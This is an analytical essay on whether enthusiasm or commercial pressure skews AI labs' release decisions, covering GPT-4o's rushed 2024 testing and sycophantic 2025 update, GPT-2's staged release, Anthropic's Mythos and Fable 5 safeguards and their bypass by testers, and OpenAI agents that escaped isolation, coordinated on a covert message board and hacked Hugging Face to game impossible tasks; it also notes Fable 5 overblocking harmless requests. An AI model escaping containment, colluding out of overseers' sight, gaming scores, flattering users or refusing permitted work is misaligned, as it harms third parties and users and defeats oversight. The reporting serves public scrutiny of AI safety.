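The laboratory that releases the system will also look biased. In the earlier example, a release had a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 15. Suppose the five laboratories' estimates of the harm follow a bell curve centred on 15, each with a one-in-ten chance of falling below 10. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of the five will typically be about 10.5, which is 30% too low. Chance alone therefore produces the same error that enthusiasm caused in the earlier example. If a company released a system when its competitors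 held back, the fact that it underestimated the danger is poor evidence that enthusiasm affected its judgement.

The 41% chance of at least one harmful release assumes that the five laboratories make errors independently. If they all rely on the same tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance falls towards 10%. If bias from enthusiasm raises each laboratory's chance of error from 10% to 20% and the errors stay independent, the chance rises to 67%.

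This is also a reason not to take much comfort from the median in a survey, since the most confident person could go ahead whatever the median researcher thought. In the quartiles Hanania gives, a quarter of researchers put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 1% or less. If the heads of five laboratories were a random sample of the researchers surveyed, the chance that at least one belonged to that quarter would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%.

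Each of the five laboratories would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 2% to bring the overall chance of a harmful release back down to 10%. Stricter standards would also make them withhold more safe systems. Giving every laboratory a veto would create the opposite problem, blocking beneficial releases. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a beneficial release harmful, at least one would veto it 41% of the time.

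### Motives for seeing high risk

People who warn about AI have motives too. A safety researcher's job and funding depend on the danger being serious. Many work among friends who share their concern, so if they changed their minds they could lose friends as well as a salary. Those who have warned in public for years would also have to admit they were wrong. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning applies to these motives as much as to a developer's hope that a system is safe.

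In surveys, safety researchers and other AI researchers differ widely on the risks. Field asked participants whether people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The survey included so few safety researchers that their exact average means little, but the difference is large. People who are already alarmed have more reason to choose a career in safety, so the difference doesn't show that such a career makes people more alarmed.

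Safety staff at AI companies can have conflicting motives. SMARTmania describes a series of interviews in which Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. That may well be true, but anyone who justifies a job this way has a reason to believe both that the danger is serious and that the work helps. The interviews are also not a fair sample of staff opinion, because the organisers approached people through their own contacts and members of safety teams were overrepresented.

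Accusing the other side of motivated reasoning does little to settle how large the risk is. Suppose a safety researcher would call the risk high 90% of the time if it were high, and 80% of the time if it were low. The warning should then multiply the odds that the risk is high by only 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125. Suppose an enthusiastic developer would call the risk low 90% of the time if it were low, and 80% of the time if it were high. The developer's reassurance should multiply the same odds by 80 ÷ 90, so a listener who hears both is left with the odds she started with.

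A statement against the speaker's interests is more informative, because fewer people would make it if it were false. Warnings from staff whose wealth depends on an AI company therefore carry some weight. For example, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes an estimate by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger that AI has a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. But Hubinger works on safety, so he also has the motives of a safety researcher.

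Relying only on people with no stake doesn't solve the problem. In the AI Impacts survey, the respondents with the least reason to defend a position on extinction were probably those who had hardly thought about it, which also made them the least prepared to judge it. It is more useful to ask whether a person's arguments hold up, and whether they would accept the same kind of evidence if it supported the opposite conclusion. Readers can sometimes judge this from the record of a particular release, but not from an opinion survey.

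## GPT-4o: the 2024 launch and the 2025 update that was withdrawn

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after about a week of tests for catastrophic risks, which some employees thought was too short. In April 2025 it released an update that users had liked in trials, although some of OpenAI's own testers felt that something was slightly wrong. The update made ChatGPT flatter people, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4o, but few releases have produced as much testimony about who knew what and when.

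### The tests of May 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could work with text, images and speech, in a live webcast on 13 May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework for safety, which covered four kinds of risk: hacking, biological and other weapons, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated "medium" or lower on all four after safeguards were applied.

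That July, the Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush these tests. According to three people familiar with the matter, testers squeezed the tests into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a party for the new product before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

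An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners", although the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests said that a week had been enough to complete them, but that this was not the best way to do it. He had foreseen the problem, and in April he and the company's leaders, including its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities.

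*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) gives a harsher account, from a source familiar with the launch. The source said that the safety teams had nine days for testing, worked more than 20 hours a day and pleaded with Murati for more time. OpenAI had not fully finished or verified the tests by the launch, though it had preliminarily found the model safe. The source said that a researcher later found that GPT-4o might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion, which would have barred its release. OpenAI responded that a flaw in the later tests had produced the higher ratings.

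OpenAI's answer could reflect motivated reasoning or a sound correction, and outsiders would need to see both sets of tests to know which.

OpenAI published its official findings nearly three months after the launch, in the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). It rated the risk from persuasion "borderline medium". The model's political articles and conversations were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated the other three risks low. Given ten attempts at each hacking task, GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It also failed all 100 trials of a test of whether it could copy itself and keep running without help. With scores like these, a few more weeks of testing would probably not have changed the low ratings.

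Some of the outside testing came after the launch in May. METR and Apollo Research, two independent organisations that test AI models, did their assessments once the text version was public. More than 100 other outside testers worked from early March until late June. Their testing after the launch is less concerning because they concentrated on the speech features, some of which OpenAI had not yet released.

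### A commercial deadline

OpenAI clearly set the launch date before the assessment. It is less clear whether it had also made the release decision, because under the fallback plan the tests could still determine which version it released. The tests were much less likely to prevent a release altogether on 13 May. The party is weak evidence in itself, because many employees expected the model to pass and a company can cancel a party more easily than a launch.

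Competition explains the date better than enthusiasm does. Google was due to open its annual developer conference on 14 May, and Kahn and colleagues' sources said OpenAI chose the day before to draw attention away from it. They also reported that Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches when safety teams asked for more time, even though the commercial teams objected. This time she said the date could not move. Enthusiasm would explain her refusal only if she was more enthusiastic about GPT-4o than about earlier models, whereas Google's conference is a difference that anyone can check.

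This comparison depends on anonymous sources, and OpenAI disputes it. The company says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. Accounts also conflict on who refused the extra time. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and claims that Altman, the chief executive, personally overruled the safety staff, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

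Kahn and colleagues heard a similar account of the release of OpenAI's next major model, o1, that September. Many employees thought it was not ready, but according to one source Altman wanted it out quickly, largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. If so, his motive was mainly commercial, even if he also admired the model.

The rush may still have affected the quality of the tests. If the testers missed something for lack of time, they would have underestimated the risk regardless of how anyone felt about the model.

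### Jan Leike's resignation

Four days after the launch, Jan Leike explained why he was leaving OpenAI. He and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had led its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) quote his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for quite some time.

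In an email to OpenAI's board, quoted in the Florida complaint, Leike wrote that the company put product and revenue first, AI capabilities and research second, and safety third. The word "shiny" suggests people were dazzled by what they had made, but his email distinguishes the appeal of technology from the appeal of money. If he was right, OpenAI put technical ambition ahead of safety, but commercial ambition ahead of both.

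Jan Leike ended his public statement about resigning from OpenAI by urging its employees to "feel the AGI" and to act with the seriousness their work deserved. He evidently thought that people who grasped how powerful the technology might become would be more careful with it. This is close to what happened to Bengio and Hinton, and the opposite of what we would expect if enthusiasm distorted safety judgement.

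Leike had inside knowledge of OpenAI and gave up a senior job there, so his criticism deserves some weight. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because a different team ran the tests in May and his quarrel with the leadership began before the launch. That quarrel may also have been partly about resources. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to the problem his team worked on. Sources told Fortune that the company never delivered it (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, 2024), and Florida alleges that the real share was 1% to 2%. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor.

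### What changed in the April 2025 update

OpenAI continued to adjust GPT-4o's behaviour after the launch. In post-training for such an update, OpenAI first teaches the model to imitate good answers. The model then writes its own answers to many requests, and OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", which measure qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, so the model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how it weights them.

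For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) blamed the model's sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, on too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), suggested that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their approval can teach a model to agree.

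OpenAI then tested the update in several ways. It ran the model on fixed sets of questions before any customer saw it, and in these "offline" evaluations the results for behaviour generally looked good. None of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users seeking help to do harm and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health.

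OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of customers and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers had made many versions and put a handful of the best through this test. The winner was known internally as HH. People preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were also more likely to come back to it each day.

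The last test was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them thought the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI says they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these tests. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. If that happened before the decision, the managers had a specific warning about sycophancy.

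The metrics favored releasing the update, but OpenAI's testers had concerns. OpenAI released it because customers in the trial had liked it. A week later, the company wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call."

The rollout of the 2025 update began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately about excessive, unearned praise. When one jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, which reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

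### Why OpenAI trusted the numbers

The decision to release the 2025 update is stronger evidence than the 2024 launch that good results outweighed a warning. OpenAI itself has published the update's favourable results, the testers' doubts and its reason for overriding them, whereas outsiders judging the launch have to choose between anonymous employees' accounts and the company's denials. OpenAI wrote about the update after it had failed, so its account may be neater than what happened, but the company did not obviously benefit from admitting that it had ignored its own experts.

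OpenAI had also said the vibe checks were meant to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. When the checks did catch such a problem, the company discounted it because of those tests. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict this, since people who want to launch a model will find it easier to trust results that favour launching.

But bias isn't needed to explain the mistake. OpenAI used customers' approval both to train the update and to test it. If people like flattery, a flattering model will do well in both. OpenAI could therefore learn from the A/B test that customers liked the new version, but hardly anything about whether they liked it for a bad reason.

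Some invented figures show how much this matters. If one update in ten is sycophantic, the odds of sycophancy are 1 to 9. If customers approve of 80% of good updates and 90% of sycophantic ones, their approval multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 80, raising them slightly to 1 to 8. If testers then find something off in 60% of sycophantic updates and 15% of good ones, their warning multiplies the odds by 4, to 1 to 2, which makes the probability of sycophancy one in three.

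A manager who assumed that customers would approve of only 20% of sycophantic updates would read the same evidence differently. The customers' approval would seem to multiply the odds by 20 ÷ 80, or a quarter, which would cancel the testers' warning and leave the probability at one in ten, where it started. The manager could reason correctly from there and still release the update because of one mistaken assumption, that people would dislike being flattered.

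OpenAI's explanation fits this reading. Willison (2025), a software developer, had found the company's first account thin but compared the second to a good investigation of a service outage. Managers might understandably trust measurements from real customers over a feeling that a few colleagues could not fully explain. The company had less excuse for having no test for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged the behaviour.

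If motives did play a part, money is a more likely one than enthusiasm. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success, and the update's manager, Nick Turley, had joined OpenAI to help it develop products that made money. He recalled that his decision in early 2023 to track usage had been controversial because researchers had until then judged their work by whether it impressed people. In April 2025 OpenAI therefore gave priority to a kind of measure that its older, more enthusiastic research culture had considered irrelevant.

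OpenAI's earlier updates to GPT-4o could help show whether the April decision reflected bias or honest error. If managers held back updates that testers loved but customers disliked, they trusted customer data even when that meant not launching. If they instead used the testers' praise to justify launching such an update, their reliance on customer data in April would look much more like a preference for launching.

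### After the withdrawal

Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Technical results seem to have influenced this decision more directly than they did either of the disputed releases. However, OpenAI knew the restored version was somewhat sycophantic, so this looks more like accepting a risk than failing to see it, although the company may have greatly underestimated the risk.

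Some OpenAI employees had worried for years that its models could harm vulnerable users. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested an earlier model in 2020 after learning that emotionally vulnerable people were relying on it, and sometimes got disturbing guidance about eating disorders and suicide. In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI noted that some early testers talked as if they were forming a bond with the model, and called for further study. Yet in April 2025 the company was not searching conversations for signs of distress. That month it also removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, Fortune (2025) reported, although this was the only category in which GPT-4o had not been rated low risk. Keeping it might not have helped, because the persuasion tests measured changes in political opinion, not flattery.

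Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The cases don't establish how often the chatbot caused or worsened a crisis, and not all of them resulted from the withdrawn update. They do show a limit of iterative deployment. OpenAI could correct the absurd praise quickly because customers noticed it within hours and mocked it in public, but a person who came to believe a chatbot's delusions in private was much less likely to report a fault.

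After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

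In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate users and better at resisting delusions. Some customers found it cold. In October Turley told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

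By then the model was the subject of several lawsuits. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* describes one filed by a Canadian mother in June 2026 over her daughter's death, and reports at least 18 related cases in California. Florida's complaint, filed the same month, also criticizes the May 2024 testing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI in October over a range of alleged illegal conduct. These are all allegations, and plaintiffs have a strong incentive to describe a hurried decision as reckless.

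Outsiders can't easily tell whether the revised launch process works. Its main promise concerns updates that customers like but testers distrust, and the public may never hear about any that OpenAI now holds back. The lawsuits could change this, because courts can order a company to hand over internal messages.

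## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview: strong results that delayed release

The public rarely hears about models that companies hold back, but two cases are well known. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nearly nine months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations. Both companies said they were holding back because the model was so capable, and both times critics suspected that the warnings were advertising. If the companies meant what they said, impressive results made them more worried about the risks, which is the opposite of the effect that enthusiasm is claimed to have.

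### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, using text from about 8 million web pages, and its makers were impressed by how much else it had learned. Without task-specific training, it beat the previous best results on seven of eight standard tests of text prediction, and it could answer some questions and produce rough summaries. It also wrote much more coherent prose than earlier models. The best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, took the model ten tries.

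When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. It published only a much smaller version, called this an experiment, and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, a process it called staged release. The gaps between versions gave researchers time to look for misuse.

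Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused the company of hyping the model, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing the work. Some complained that journalists had tried GPT-2 before other scientists could. GPT-2 was mainly an enlarged version of a known design, so withholding it could only delay others from building a similar model. Two recent graduates of Brown University published their own replica in August.

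By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August, so releasing the full model added little danger. There was some reason for concern, since researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi calls GPT-2 harmless in retrospect but thinks the worry was reasonable, because OpenAI did not know what the model could do.

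If enthusiasm distorted OpenAI's judgement, it made the danger look larger. The feared harm depended on how convincing GPT-2's writing was, so the people most impressed by the writing had the most reason to fear it.

OpenAI may also have wanted publicity. It created a for-profit arm in March 2019 and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July, though the timing alone doesn't show that the warning helped attract the money. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, so it lost no sales by delaying the release, which makes GPT-2 a poor test of whether the company was sincere.

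### What Anthropic said about Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much more to lose by waiting, because it sells access to its models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. This worried the company enough to hold a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use an early version widely. The reviewers wanted to be confident that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February. The review was short, and Anthropic found some of the problems in its safety processes only after staff had started using the model.

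The public first learned of Anthropic's concern through an accidental leak. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes the leaked draft announcement, in which the company warned that models would soon exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could cope with.

Anthropic's official announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on 7 April. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to take complete control of a machine.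 Developers had already fixed these flaws. Anthropic concluded that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Anthropic therefore gave the model only to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. They included 11 launch partners (among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business) and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay for access. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release models of similar ability once it had developed better safeguards and tried them on a less dangerous model.

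Anthropic states in the system card that its safety framework did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, so the decision was a judgement by people who had seen the results. They considered the catastrophic risks covered by the framework to be low and described the model as the best-behaved they had trained, though its rare misbehaviour was more worrying because the model was so capable.

Some of these reassuring judgements rested on weak evidence. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests that they could no longer measure its limits, and the company relied more on trends and its own staff's opinions of the model. Late in the process, it also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. On biological weapons, Anthropic conceded that under a very literal reading of one danger threshold, Mythos Preview and many other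 models already gave "significant help" to dangerous groups by making them more productive. It adopted a narrower reading and said it would probably revise the wording. The narrower reading may be sensible, but people who wanted a reassuring answer would also be tempted to reinterpret the threshold.

### Independent checks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model's hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6,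 averaged 16.

These simulations were easier than many real attacks because nobody was defending the network and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against strong defences. The model failed a separate simulation of an industrial system.

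In May AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the rise from 3 to 6, but the industrial result was new. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies this version as the one Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April. If that is right, AISI's first results understated the capabilities of the model those partners had.

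Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests to check whether Anthropic had exaggerated. It found that Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at exploiting known flaws, about seven months ahead of the recent trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Much of the lead came from a few tests. Anthropic designed one of them, but others came from outside.

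The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, but that its advantage in finding flaws might be mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

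### The release, suspension and return of Fable 5

On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organisations to the project and that the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

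Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a somewhat stronger successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic reserved for selected partners. Fable 5 added classifiers, separate AI systems that looked for requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release".

By then Anthropic had tested the safeguards extensively, but the assessment was incomplete. Outsiders competing for rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that in a test of mostly simple tasks, an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. However, AISI got past the safeguards for single requests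 within a few hours and for some multi-step tasks after about two days, though it did not complete a long attack. It called these results interim, from a "compressed testing window", and warned that the time taken did not measure the safeguards' strength.

The lack of any success in 1,000 hours is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is compatible with a true rate of about one success every 330 hours. Once the model was public, a thousand attackers could put in several times that effort in one evening. The calculation also assumes that every hour is equally likely to succeed, but skilled attackers would do better than average ones.

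Anthropic wrote that its priority had been to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could", so it was under pressure to finish. It responded partly by blocking more than it needed to. An IBM security researcher complained that the model refused even to read a blog post on the subject. Anthropic also disclosed AISI's progress when it launched the model, so it knew the safeguards were imperfect and chose to accept the remaining risk. It may still have underestimated that risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 described breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which seems optimistic given what AISI had achieved in two days.

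Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports a source's claim that officials gave the company 90 minutes. The officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit it. Amazon was a partner in Project Glasswing and had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

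Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and argued that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company had tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. Anthropic said government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

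If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's discovery gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. The discovery is therefore weak evidence that the release was reckless, but outsiders did quickly find a gap that Anthropic's own testing had left open.

### Alarm, advertising or both

Anthropic's staff may have been so impressed by Mythos that they became alert to its dangers. The warning may also have been promotion, because calling a model too dangerous to sell can make it more attractive to buyers. Both explanations could be true.

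The lost revenue is evidence that Anthropic was sincere, but weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic did not sell its best model to most of its customers for nine weeks, but it might not have been able to serve them anyway. Even in June, it expected demand for Fable 5 to strain its computing capacity and planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks. The free use also cost Anthropic less than the $100 million in credits suggests. Fable 5's prices were 40% of Mythos Preview's, so the same amount of use would have cost $40 million in June. Participants were also potential customers, who could build the model into their work before they had to pay.

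Anthropic gained a lot of publicity. Some of the world's largest companies put their names to a project based on its model's power, and the announcement included test scores and comments from partners alongside the warning. But the warning was risky if it was meant as marketing, because a company that advertises danger may also attract regulators. Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive abilities with American officials since before the April announcement, which may have made them quicker to act in June.

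The independent tests are evidence against the simplest version of the marketing charge, that Anthropic made up the danger. They don't show what Anthropic's motives were, because a true warning can also be good advertising. The best evidence of sincere concern is the internal review in February, which had no public audience to impress, although we know about it only because Anthropic later disclosed it.

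In June, Anthropic also used an argument that its critics had used against it. A startup called AISLE had claimed that even small models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased in April. When Amazon's findings threatened Fable 5, Anthropic argued that weaker models could do the same. The cases differ because recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding and exploiting it, and because Anthropic tested its claim on many models. Still, a company with a stake in the answer has a reason to stress its model's unique abilities when announcing it and to stress how ordinary they are when defending its release.

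The evidence best fits a concern that was real but also useful to the company. It is less clear that enthusiasm caused it. Fear of lawsuits or regulation could have produced the same caution, since a company could face either if its model helped criminals break into banks. Whatever the motive, Anthropic's staff did not become complacent about what the model could do.

### Judging the model and judging its safeguards

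In April, when Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview, it had to judge how dangerous the model's abilities were. By June, when deciding to release Fable 5, it also had to judge whether its safeguards would contain them. Enthusiasm for a model could make people expect it to be good at hacking, but they could also be enthusiastic about the safeguards and so expect them to hold.

These errors do not necessarily cancel out. In the earlier example, releasing a model brought a benefit of 10 and carried a 1.5% probability of a harm of 1,000. Suppose that probability comes from a 30% chance that the model would cause the harm without safeguards and a 5% chance that the safeguards fail. An enthusiastic team might overestimate the first chance at 36% and underestimate the second at 2.5%. Multiplying these gives 0.9%, or an expected harm of 9, so the team releases a model that it should have held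 back, even though its warnings about the model are sincere and exaggerate the danger.

Judgements about safeguards are also more open to motivated reasoning than judgements about capabilities. One working attack proves that a model can carry it out, but a safeguard that has withstood many attacks could still fail. The people who built a safeguard may be proud of it, and for them a safe release is the technical success they were hoping for.

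Developers have to make this judgement again whenever they relax a safeguard. Anthropic told customers in June that it wanted to reduce false alarms as quickly as it could, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an update to the biology safeguards that substantially reduced them. In October, Anthropic gave qualifying security professionals wider access to its models' cyber abilities. Customers notice immediately when a model refuses harmless requests, but they may never notice that a safeguard has become too weak.

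## OpenAI in 2026: staff warnings, escaped agents and halted training

Safeguards matter before release too, because a company has to run a new model to test it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training twice, released its most capable public model, announced a solution to a famous mathematical problem and decided against releasing another model. OpenAI gave dates for most of these events in its reports, so outsiders can check whether excitement came before a lapse in caution.

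### The employees' emails

Some months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no new security measures. This account comes from *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article of 29 September (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026).

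The Times saw the employees' messages, so the warning is well documented. It is less clear whether the reporters also read the executives' answer or heard about it from the employees, who remained anonymous. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security.

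If the executives did give this answer, it is good evidence of deadline pressure but no evidence either way about enthusiasm. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of a security firm, blamed competition, telling the Times that OpenAI had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure".

The complaint also differed from the one about GPT-4o in 2024, because these employees were worried about what a model might do during safety tests, while the GPT-4o testers had wanted more time to find out what the model was capable of. Testers have to encourage a model to hack in order to measure how well it can, so a badly monitored test can lead to a harmful hack.

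### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs in May and June. The runs used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well. Many of the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. On 12 May one left a note for others in a shared internal software service, which agents came to use as a message board. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet.

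An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not recognise the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a second missed chance on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the alert to agents using the board to move through the network, but decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted its hacking tests.

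By 8 July the agents had a new board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were trying to get a passing score anyway by getting round a check that OpenAI's scoring program did not make.

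The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity in their own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day.

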